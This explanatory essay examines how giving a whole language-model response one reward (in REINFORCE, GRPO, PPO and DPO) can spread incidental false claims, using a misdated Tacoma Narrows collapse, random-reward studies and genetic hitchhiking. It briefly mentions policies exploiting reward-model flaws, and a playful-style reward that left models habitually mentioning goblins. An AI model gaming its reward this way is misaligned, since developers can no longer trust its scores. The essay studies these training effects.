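# Sequence-level rewards and the reinforcement of incidental false claims in language models

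## What does it mean to give a whole response one reward?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers usually first train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents, then adjust it so that its answers become more useful or more often right. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it went, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A language model usually produces a whole response and receives one reward for all of it, called a sequence-level reward.

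A response has many separate parts, though. Consider a model asked why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell. This suspension bridge in Washington State collapsed on November 7, 1940. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, from the state's transportation department (WSDOT), gives "torsional flutter" as the primary explanation, while noting that engineers still disagree about parts of the story. Roughly, a cable band slipped, the deck began to twist instead of rippling up and down, and the twisting reinforced itself until the structure gave way. Suppose the model explains all this correctly but dates the collapse to 1942, and the response earns a high reward for its explanation. If it would have earned exactly the same reward with the right year, the wrong year is an incidental false claim, meaning a false statement whose presence did not affect the reward.

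Training makes the rewarded response more likely. The response includes "1942".

### How a response comes about, and how it gets its score

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws an end marker. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for assigning these probabilities. A complete response sampled during training is a rollout. Rollouts can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work on this subject, gives lengths of about 500 tokens for a grade-school math problem, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems, and often 100,000 to 500,000 for agents that use tools over many turns.

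When it reaches the year, the policy might assign a probability of 0.7 to "1940" and 0.1 to "1942". (These figures are invented and treat a year as a single token, though many models split it into several.) Sampling will then produce 1942 about one time in ten, even though 1940, the correct year, is by far the most likely token.

The reward can come from people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. It then used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. The reward model is trained so that the gap between two responses' numbers predicts the odds that a labeler would prefer one over the other. Finally, the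 policy answered prompts and learned from the reward model's scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Labelers in that procedure don't have to mark individual sentences as true or false. A labeler who noticed the wrong year would have to weigh it against a good explanation, and the reward model would learn only from the response's rank. The InstructGPT team asked labelers to consider truthfulness, but when its criteria conflicted, it put helpfulness first in the training data and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

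When a question has a checkable answer, a program can supply the reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a rule that compares the model's final answer with the known solution. The model must put this answer in a set place, such as a box. A second rule rewards the required format, and the total reward is the sum of the two. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit flaws in such models during large training runs. The accuracy reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result. A false statement partway through a solution therefore doesn't lower it if the final answer is right.

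### Why one number reaches every token

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. Logarithms turn products into sums, so

log π(response | prompt) = log π(token 1 | prompt) + log π(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log π(token T | prompt, all earlier tokens)

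where π is the policy and T the number of tokens. In the small example the three logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 and the simplest of the "policy-gradient" methods, builds on this sum. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) to raise that quantity fastest. REINFORCE samples a response, finds the gradient of its log-probability, and takes a step in that direction whose size depends on the reward R:

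change in parameters ∝ R × [∇ log π(token 1) + ∇ log π(token 2) + … + ∇ log π(token T)]

R is outside the bracket, so it multiplies every token's term, including the terms for the tokens that explain the twisting deck and for the token "1942". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the formula by differentiating the expected reward. The shared R follows from maximizing average reward when only a response's total score is known.

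*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) explains why treating each token as a separate decision does not, alone, change the update when the only reward arrives at the end. This method multiplies each token's term by the reward still to come, which is R at every position, so the update is the same as when the whole response is treated as one decision.

Tokens that share the same multiplier can still get updates of different sizes. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per candidate token. When a response is rewarded, the gradient raises the raw score of each sampled token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. That factor is 0.9 for "1942", which has a probability of 0.1, and 0.01 for a near-certain "the" at 0.99. The scores of the other candidates at each position fall in proportion to their own probabilities, so the corresponding factor for "1940", the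 alternative to "1942", is −0.7. An unlikely error is therefore reinforced strongly when it appears in a rewarded response, although it rarely appears.

### Baselines and GRPO

If every reward is positive, plain REINFORCE makes every response it samples more likely, including bad ones, and learns only because it pushes the good ones harder. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, from the reward. The result is called the advantage. The update makes the tokens in the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

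Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not, on average, change what the model learns. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the standard proof. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, so the gradient of that sum is zero. As long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen, its expected contribution to the update is the baseline multiplied by this gradient, which is also zero. The baseline does change the noise, meaning how far a single sampled update strays from the average one.

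Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, has the model answer the same question many times (64 in its own training run), scores every answer, and computes for answer i

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then assigns Aᵢ to every token of answer i. Here is an invented group of four answers to the bridge question, with their reward model scores. The scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

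| Answer | Explanation | Year given | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Torsional flutter, worked through | 1942 | 7 | +1.41 |
| B | "High winds", no mechanism | 1940 | 5 | 0 |
| C | "High winds", no mechanism | 1940 | 5 | 0 |
| D | An earthquake | 1940 | 3 | −1.41 |

Training makes the false year in A more likely along with the good explanation, and makes the true year in D less likely along with the earthquake. Judging by this group alone, training has made the model slightly worse at dating the collapse, even though the scores weren't based on dates. But one group is a poor guide, since other groups will contain good explanations with the right year.

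Mishra and colleagues state as a general theorem that, when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every position in a rollout the same advantage. It therefore assigns credit between rollouts but not within them. They also show that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the model learns only from differences in reward between the group's rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls a group whose answers all score the same the method's one blind spot, because the model learns nothing from it.

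Several details of GRPO complicate the picture without changing it much:

- The original version averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a long answer gets a smaller push than one in a short answer. In Lambert's worked example the per-token gradient is 0.25 in a four-token answer and 0.14 in a seven-token one.
- Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers score alike, and some later variants drop it.
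- A clipping rule, taken over from an older algorithm, stops pushing a token once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. A further penalty, which many recent reasoning setups leave out, discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Both act token by token.

The last pair can change the probabilities of two tokens in the same answer by different amounts, but contains no information about which token earned the reward.

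### What a value function could add

The older algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which InstructGPT used. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. In its usual form PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. For a language model, this is a second network that takes the prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the final score. The prediction can change with each token, and the change gives that token a signal of its own:

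δₜ = rₜ + V(text after token t) − V(text before token t)

Here V is the prediction and rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero until the end of the response if we ignore the drift penalty. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but RLHF implementations almost always omit this.) The advantage of token t is δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much credit flows back from later tokens.

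Suppose V starts at 5 for the bridge question, rises to 7 during the explanation of flutter, and stays there when the year 1942 comes at the end. The final score is 7. The tokens of the explanation get positive advantages, while the year gets zero because the prediction did not change at that point or afterwards. A good value function can therefore give different advantages to tokens in the same response, which GRPO cannot do with a single reward for the whole response.

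The credit depends on where the year appears, however. If the response opens with "The bridge, which fell in 1942," and only then explains, the year's own δ is still zero, but the later gains flow back to it. With λ = 1, the year is credited with the full 2 points. With λ = 0.95, a gain fifty tokens later reaches it at about 8 percent of its strength. Even in the best case, the false year gets zero credit rather than negative credit, because a value function trained to predict the score should not drop at an error that doesn't affect the score.

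All this assumes an accurate V, which is hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for omitting the value function. It is typically another model about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. The reward model also usually scores only the last token, which makes it difficult to train a value function that is accurate at every token. Zhang describes the quality of these token-level baselines as still debated. So although PPO gives different tokens different credit in principle, that credit may be inaccurate in practice.

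### Preference pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of responses in which a labeler preferred one to the other, and they train the policy directly to raise the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. For each pair the update is

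weight × [∇ log π(preferred response) − ∇ log π(rejected response)]

DPO gives each pair of responses a single weight, which is larger when the current model, relative to a frozen reference copy, favors the rejected response. Each response's log-probability is again a sum over its tokens. If we train on answers A and D from the table, with A preferred, every token of A gets the same positive multiplier, including the incorrect "1942", and every token of D gets the same negative multiplier, including the correct "1940". DPO has no advantages or group means, but like GRPO, it treats each response as a unit.

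### The worry

Deciding which parts of a response deserve the reward it received is the credit assignment problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) frames it as a causal question about which actions are responsible for the return. By that standard, GRPO is wrong to spread the reward evenly over the bridge response, because the explanation earned all of it and the year earned none. In a survey that runs to the end of July 2026, Zhang counts 56 core methods for assigning credit more finely. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed another that October in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. They also start from GRPO's shared advantage, and object that the updates it produces for individual tokens do not always point toward higher reward.

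One reason to keep scoring whole answers, according to Jang, is that the qualities developers care about, such as whether an answer helped or whether code passed its tests, often belong to the whole answer and exist only once it is finished. Rewards for single tokens also tend to be misspecified. But scoring whole answers makes updates noisy, and the noise can grow quickly with length. The variance of the update has one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens, and a 500-token answer has 124,750 pairs. Jang concludes that, in the worst case, the difficulty of credit assignment grows with the square of the length.

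In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, criticized giving a whole response one reward. In his example, a model makes about a hundred attempts at a math problem and three reach the correct answer. In those three, "every single token gets upweighted", including the tokens in wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a long piece of work yields a single number, which training then applies to every part of it. A person who had solved the problem would review the solution and sort the good parts from the bad. Karpathy still thought the earlier imitation methods were much worse, and he doubted that automated judges of each step were a ready replacement.

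Karpathy's description is accurate for GRPO, and it restates the theorem of Mishra and colleagues in plainer words. It fits PPO less well the better PPO's value function works. He is also right that any single update reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt, but he did not measure how much of that effect remains after many thousands of updates. His example differs a little from the bridge example, because a wrong turn in a math solution may have helped by ruling something out, whereas the year 1942 is assumed not to have helped the score. Karpathy called the effect "noise", and noise can average out over enough attempts, so the mechanism alone is not enough to tell whether a model trained this way will misdate the collapse more often.

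## Does equal credit make an incidental false claim more common?

Karpathy described equal credit as noise in the interview with Patel, but nine years earlier he had explained why such noise need not matter. His example was a small neural network that learned the video game Pong from wins and losses alone. If the network returns the ball well at frame 50 and then misses at frame 150, training discourages everything it did in that lost game, including the good return. But a good return makes a win slightly more likely, so over thousands or millions of games, training encourages good returns more than it discourages them. After about 200,000 games, his network was slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

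The 2016 argument is about moves that affect the result. A bad return loses points, so enough games will correct it. The wrong year in the bridge answer doesn't lower the reward, so averaging over more responses can't correct it. At best, the updates that make the year more likely and those that make it less likely will cancel, leaving its probability unchanged. The 2025 worry therefore depends on whether they cancel.

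### The average push on a false date

Take a model that always gives a year and chooses between two, 1942 with probability q and 1940 with probability 1 − q. What follows is derivation. By the update rule for raw scores, or logits, a response with advantage A pushes the logit of 1942 by (1 − q) × A if it says 1942 and by −q × A if it says 1940. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

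expected push = q(1 − q) × (mean A with 1942) − (1 − q)q × (mean A with 1940)

The baseline is the same in both means and cancels, so

expected push = q(1 − q) × (mean reward with 1942 − mean reward with 1940)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the reward and the presence of the false date, which measures how much the two vary together. If the reward doesn't depend on the date, and responses with the false date are otherwise like the rest, the two means are equal and the expected push is zero.

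A rare error gets a strong push when it appears in a rewarded response, but the correct responses cancel that push on average. Suppose q is 0.1, every response earns 6 whichever year it gives, and there is no baseline. In ten typical responses, the one with 1942 raises that year's logit by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The nine with 1940 lower it by 0.6 each, which also totals 5.4.

### Eight rollouts

A single update can still reinforce the false date even if the average effect is zero. Suppose the model answers the bridge question eight times. Four answers are rewarded and get an advantage of +1, and the other four get −1. Four of the eight answers contain the false date. If date and reward are independent, all 70 ways of distributing the false dates among the answers are equally likely.

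| False dates among the four rewarded answers | Arrangements | Net credit of the false date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 | 16 | −2 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | +4 |

The false date becomes more likely in 17 arrangements, becomes less likely in 17 and does not change in 36. For example, when three of the four false dates fall in rewarded answers, they receive three credits of +1 and one of −1, for a net credit of +2. Because a group's advantages sum to zero, the net credit equals the total push on the logit before scaling by group size, answer length or learning rate.

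When one of eight rollouts succeeds and four contain the false date, the date's net credit is never zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a rewarded rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. The paper is about rare correct answers that the model reached by luck, but the formula applies equally to everything else in those answers. Here the successful rollout gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the date's net credit is +1.5 if the successful rollout contains it and −1.5 if not. The root mean square is 1.5, as in the table, but now every group makes the date more or less likely.

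Over many groups these steps form a random walk. After N groups the typical total is about 1.5 × √N, while the average per group shrinks toward zero. Karpathy's averaging applies to the average per group, but the total can keep growing. Suppose one unit of credit moves the logit by 0.01. A hundred groups would typically move a date's probability from 50 percent to about 54 or 46 percent, and 10,000 groups might move it to roughly 80 or 20 percent. But few training runs include 10,000 groups about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. These random changes are also about as likely to remove a false claim as to spread it, so across many facts they mostly change which errors a model makes.

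I say "mostly" because a zero average push on the logit isn't quite a zero average change in probability.

If a model gives a date with 10 percent probability, raising the date's logit by 1 increases that probability to 23 percent, and lowering it by 1 reduces it to 4 percent. The average of the two outcomes is 13.6 percent. Equal logit changes in both directions therefore make rare claims a little more common on average, and common ones a little rarer. With changes of 0.1, the average is 10.04 percent, so the effect is tiny unless the steps are large.

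### Rewards from a coin toss

Researchers can test the zero average by assigning rewards at random, which makes every feature of a response incidental, including whether its answer is correct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proved that GRPO's advantages average zero under such rewards. They also showed that the credit correct answers receive by chance varies most when half the group is correct. The same algebra applies to answers that contain a false date.

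The measured changes were often far from zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Under rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, the share of responses in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained nothing from such rewards.

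Shao and colleagues blame GRPO's clipping rule, which gives tokens that are already likely more room to gain probability. Chen and colleagues dispute this. In the same Qwen model, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary update. Accuracy also often rose with clipping switched off. They did find that clipping made the model more certain of its choices, whatever those were. On harder problems, accuracy under random rewards resembled a random walk.

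A third explanation is memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards to examine this possibility. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that the Qwen model could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review treats the question as open.

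Memorization can't be the only explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained one checkpoint of OLMo 2, an open model, eight times with random rewards. Its accuracy started at 13.5 percent, and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The mean gain across all eight runs was 26.8 points. But across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

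Chance would produce the wide spread between runs, but it doesn't fully explain the large mean gain. Part of the gain may come from the lopsidedness described above, since a feature that starts at 13.5 percent has much more room to rise than to fall. Mao and colleagues point to abilities the model already had but seldom used. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs on another checkpoint still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

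The set of prompts also matters. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reproduced the Qwen gains with 100 math prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, the gains on one math test were minimal, and scores on another fell. They argue that repetition on a narrow set makes a model more likely to say what it already tended to say. This explanation fits Qwen better than their own run on OLMo 3, where training on 100 math prompts made the model slightly more certain while its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86 to about 32 percent. If training had only made the model's usual answers more likely, a model that was right 86 percent of the time should have become more accurate. It seems instead to have drifted in an arbitrary direction.

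Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied reasoning text under a real reward that covered only the final answer. They trained three small models on grade-school math, five times each, and measured how well other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the five reward-trained copies were worse at guessing answers from one another's reasoning than copies trained to imitate written solutions, which suggests that their reasoning had drifted in different directions. The reward-trained copies of Qwen, which mostly had to learn to stop after answering, did better than the imitation-trained copies. One Llama example confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog, which is about as close as these experiments come to an incidental false claim. The comparison somewhat favors imitation, because training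 on the same written solutions keeps the copies similar.

So the derivation gives the average first-order effect correctly, but real training can still change unrewarded features substantially. No false factual statements were counted in these experiments. If training mainly sharpens existing habits, it would make 1942 more common in a model that already usually outputs it, and rarer in one that usually outputs 1940.

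### When the false date keeps good company

The covariance is no longer zero if false dates occur more often in higher-scoring answers. Suppose half of the answers are detailed, score 7 on average and misdate the collapse 20 percent of the time. The other half are brief, score 5 on average and misdate it 5 percent of the time. Answers with the false date then average 6.6 and the others 5.91. Overall q is 0.125, so the expected push is 0.125 × 0.875 × 0.69, or about +0.075 per answer. This push is positive even though the date doesn't affect the score, and the expected total grows in proportion to the number of answers instead of its square root. A reward model would have to deduct about 0.69 points for a wrong year to cancel the push.

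This calculation gives the date a single logit, whatever text comes before it, but a language model can adjust the date's probability based on that text. If the detail comes first, the relevant comparison is between answers with the same detailed opening. Among those, the year makes no difference to the reward, so training doesn't push the model toward either the right or the wrong year. But training still makes detailed openings more common, and 20 percent of the answers that follow them give a false date. As the share of detailed answers goes from half to all, the overall rate of false dates rises from 12.5 to 20 percent. If the year comes first, training can directly favor the wrong year, provided that better explanations tend to follow it.

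Rewarding confidence can have the same effect. If raters prefer an exact year to "around 1940", training will make the model give exact years more often, and some of them will be wrong.

The best-documented case from a deployed system involves word choice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful style. When it compared outputs for the same task, it found that this reward was higher for those containing the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. This comparison measures the formula's difference in means on real training data. It doesn't show whether the words themselves earned the extra reward or came along with a playful style. OpenAI leans toward the first explanation, since it says it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature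 metaphors.

### Spread to other prompts

A model computes the logit for "1942" from parameters that it also uses for other prompts. To first order, an update on one prompt changes a token's logit on another by the learning rate times the credit times the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is positive, an update that happens to reinforce "1942" in an explanation of the collapse also raises the logit for "1942" when someone asks only for the year.

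The same overlap can help. If other prompts ask for the year and training rewards the right one, their updates also make 1942 less likely in the explanation. These updates consistently push in the same direction, so with enough such prompts they should outweigh the effects of chance.

OpenAI's goblins show that a habit can spread beyond the setting where it is rewarded. The company applied the reward only under ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Yet during training, creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Spread has limits, though, since grade-school math performance dropped sharply in Clay and colleagues' OLMo 3 run while general-knowledge scores fell only from about 65 to 62 percent.

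### Repeated passes over the same pairs

Fresh rollouts can reverse a chance imbalance, but an imbalance in a fixed set of preference pairs repeats on every pass. If ten pairs of answers are identical except for the year, and labelers who don't know the year choose by coin toss, the false date will win at least seven of the ten about 17 percent of the time.

DPO's weighting shrinks the push as the model comes to fit the pairs, but the fitting can go surprisingly far. If the split is seven to three and training continues until the loss stops falling, the policy's log-odds for 1942 over 1940 rise by log(7/3)/β, where β sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its reference copy. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the rise is 8.5, enough to take the false date from 10 percent to 99.8 percent. That is a derivation for an extreme case. Real pairs differ in many other ways, which would account for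 most of the preferences, and developers usually stop long before the loss levels off. (Mask-DPO, a variant of the method, leaves false sentences in preferred answers out of the update.)

Mao and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models on a fixed store of responses with random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each. The checkpoint that started at 13.5 percent gained 4.5 points on average when trained on another checkpoint's responses, though one run reached 80 percent. It gained 13.7 points on average when trained on its own stored responses. The same checkpoint also changed a lot with fresh responses, so repetition wasn't necessary for large swings, and the experiment doesn't show how much it added.

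### Imitating only the winners

Some developers sample many responses, train the model to imitate only the highest-scoring ones, and then repeat the cycle with the new model. Suppose each round keeps ten responses to the bridge question and the new model reproduces their mix of dates exactly. A false date that starts in 10 percent of responses has a 35 percent chance of appearing in none of the ten, in which case it disappears. It has a 7 percent chance of appearing in three or more, and the new model then gives it at least 30 percent of the time.

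The average over many such histories stays at 10 percent, but each one ends at 0 or 100 percent, so the model has a 10 percent chance of ending up always giving the false date. This happens quickly. The expected value of q(1 − q), which measures how far the model is from always or never giving the false date, falls by a tenth each round, leaving about 12 percent of its initial value after twenty rounds. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Real training drifts more slowly because it fits the winners only partly and often mixes in older data.

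Theorists have studied a similar problem in much simpler settings, where an algorithm repeatedly picks one of a few options. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls updates "committal" when they entrench early luck by changing what the algorithm samples next. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) restates a proof that natural policy gradient, a more aggressive relative of REINFORCE, can settle permanently on a worse option when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) attributes the difference between the natural and plain gradients to how quickly an option takes over if the algorithm happens to keep drawing it. Under the natural gradient, the probability left for the alternatives shrinks exponentially, so there is a real chance of never drawing them again. Under the plain gradient,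 it shrinks only about as fast as one over the number of draws, slowly enough for the alternatives to come back. In these proofs one option is better, but when two dates earn the same reward, training has no better option to return to.

Imitation also played a part in the goblin case. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation, and it describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training text for later models. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

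### A false claim in every rollout

Once a model says 1942 every time, group-relative training can neither strengthen the claim nor remove it. The net credit of the false date is now the sum of all the advantages in the group, which is zero. This holds even if the reward does depend on the date. Suppose the reward model deducts two points for a wrong year. Every rollout loses two points, the group's mean falls by two, and the advantages are exactly what they were before. (The original GRPO also divides by each answer's length, so the weighted credits may not sum to zero, but at q = 1 the logit has nowhere left to go.)

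A false claim that the model makes 99 percent of the time is nearly as hard to correct. It will appear in all eight rollouts of a group 92 percent of the time, and in all 64 rollouts of a larger group 53 percent of the time. When a rollout has the right year and the reward favors it, that rollout can get a large advantage, so correction is possible but slow to start.

*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports a pattern that might reflect this. It tracked a model's uncertainty at important decision points during training on a right-or-wrong reward. Uncertainty fell in both correct and incorrect responses, but it fell faster in the incorrect ones, and by the end the model was more confident where it was wrong. Training may have made the model more confident in those errors. Or it may have fixed the errors the model was unsure about and left the ones it was confident in from the start, which would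 produce the same pattern.

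## What is hitchhiking in biology, and does the idea carry over to training?

A gene variant that isn't useful itself can still become more common, either by chance (genetic drift) or because it is inherited along with a useful variant, which biologists call hitchhiking. Similarly, a false date can become more common in a model's answers during training without improving their scores, either by chance or because it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

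### A gene that gets a lift

A chromosome carries many genes, and most genes come in several variants. A new mutation that helps its carriers reproduce starts out on a single chromosome, next to the variants already there. As the carriers multiply, they pass on the mutation and its neighboring variants, including neutral ones, which don't affect survival or reproduction.

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how far a neutral neighbor would spread. The limit comes from recombination, the exchange of stretches between paired chromosomes during sexual reproduction, which can put the useful mutation next to a different neighbor. Let c be the chance that recombination separates two genes in one generation. It is tiny for genes that lie close together and one half for genes on different chromosomes. Let s be the mutation's advantage, so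 that s = 0.1 means carriers leave 10 percent more offspring. Once the mutation has spread to a whole population of size N, the neutral variant that started on the other chromosomes keeps a fraction of its original frequency equal to roughly

(c / s) × log N

where log is the natural logarithm. The approximation works when the result is well below one. Take a population of a million, an advantage of 10 percent, and two neutral variants that each start at 50 percent. The exact values in the paper then give these results:

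| Chance of separation per generation (c) | Final share of the variant that began beside the mutation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 93% |
| 0.005 | 74% |

In a classroom example by Carr (2017), *Example of "hitchhiking effect" in a haploid model*, a neutral variant that starts at 20 percent stays at about 20 percent when the recombination rate c is 0.2, because recombination breaks its link to the useful mutation within a few generations. In bacteria that do not recombine, by contrast, the whole genome spreads with the useful mutation, as Charlesworth (2008) notes in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*.

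The neutral variant that benefits is the one that happened to be on the chromosome where the useful mutation arose. In the row for c = 0.001, each variant has an even chance of ending at 93 percent or at 7 percent, so its expected share is still 50 percent. The random updates to the bridge date also produce an average change of zero, although each individual case involves a real change. The changes in hitchhiking are larger, since one useful mutation can carry a neutral variant most of the way to 100 percent.

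Maynard Smith and Haigh wanted to know why large populations have only slightly more genetic variation than small ones. Under drift alone, two neutral variants coexist for a time roughly proportional to the population's size, so they should last 10,000 times as long in a population of 100 million as in one of 10,000. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that with hitchhiking they would last about four times as long. Charlesworth doubts that hitchhiking explains the enzyme data that prompted the work, but geneticists now use the theory to find traces of past selection in DNA.

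Recombination also affects whether the losing variant survives. In Maynard Smith and Haigh's simulations with 200 individuals and a 10 percent advantage, the losing variant vanished in 7 of 17 completed sweeps when the recombination fraction c was 0.01, and in none of 13 when c was 0.05. A surviving variant can recover later if something else favors it.

### Bit strings with one score

A genetic algorithm is a search program modeled on evolution. Its candidate solutions are strings of 0s and 1s, and each string receives a single score, its fitness. Strings with higher fitness get more copies in the next generation. The program then swaps segments between pairs of strings (crossover) and flips a few bits at random. Fitness works like a sequence-level reward, since one score determines how much every bit in the string is copied.

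Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem that was supposed to be easy for a genetic algorithm. They divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earned 8 points, and an incomplete block earned nothing. Completing neighboring blocks earned bonuses meant as stepping stones to the full string, with 16 points for a pair and 32 for a group of four. Finishing the string earned a further 64.

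The bonuses for pairs and groups of four blocks slowed the search. With 128 strings in the population, the program needed 590 generations on average to find the perfect string with the bonuses and 427 without them. A string with two neighboring blocks complete scored 32 points, compared with 8 for a string with one block, so its copies took over almost the whole population within a few generations. Those copies often had many 0s in their other half. Useful blocks already completed there in other strings became rare or disappeared, and the program had to find them again.

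When these 0s spread, they were incidental in the same way as the wrong year, because changing one 0 to a 1 in a block with several 0s doesn't change the score. But the program can't finish while the 0s remain, so the fitness score eventually rewards removing them, whereas a reward that ignores dates never rewards removing "1942".

In a later paper, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest dropped all the bonuses and compared the genetic algorithm with simpler methods. Random-mutation hill climbing keeps a single string, flips one randomly chosen bit, and accepts the change unless the score falls. It found the perfect string after an average of 6,179 evaluations over 200 runs, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334. Two other hill climbers, which accepted a change only if it raised the score, never found it within 256,000 evaluations. In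 *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute random-mutation hill climbing's advantage over these two to its acceptance of equal scores, which lets it keep changing bits that don't yet affect the score.

Hitchhiking can't be blamed for the whole tenfold gap, because the two programs differ in many ways. Mitchell and colleagues blame it "at least in part", and their follow-up gives more direct support. They put 24 meaningless bits between blocks so that crossover would separate the blocks more often, enlarged the population to 2,000 and weakened selection. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly and the population kept all eight blocks. Because they made these changes together, it's unclear how much the extra distance contributed.

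Mitchell and colleagues also analyzed an idealized program that draws each string at random and saves any complete block it finds. By their formula, it would need only about 700 evaluations. It wouldn't work on a real problem because it has to know in advance which blocks are wanted. Much of its speed comes from drawing samples independently, so a string that succeeds in one block doesn't affect what the program tries in the others. Language models also draw a new response each time, so this result is directly relevant to whether hitchhiking carries over to training.

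### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to illustrate the difference between a trait that causes success and one that only accompanies it. The toy is a closed container divided by disks whose holes get smaller toward the bottom. It holds balls of three sizes, and each size has its own color. When someone shakes the toy, the small balls, which are all green, fall to the bottom. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes this as selection for size but not for color, even though the two always go together.

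There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait, as Sober (2008) puts it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, if organisms with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it, whatever the reason. In the bridge example, if the best explanation in a group happens to include "1942", there is selection of the false year and selection for the explanation.

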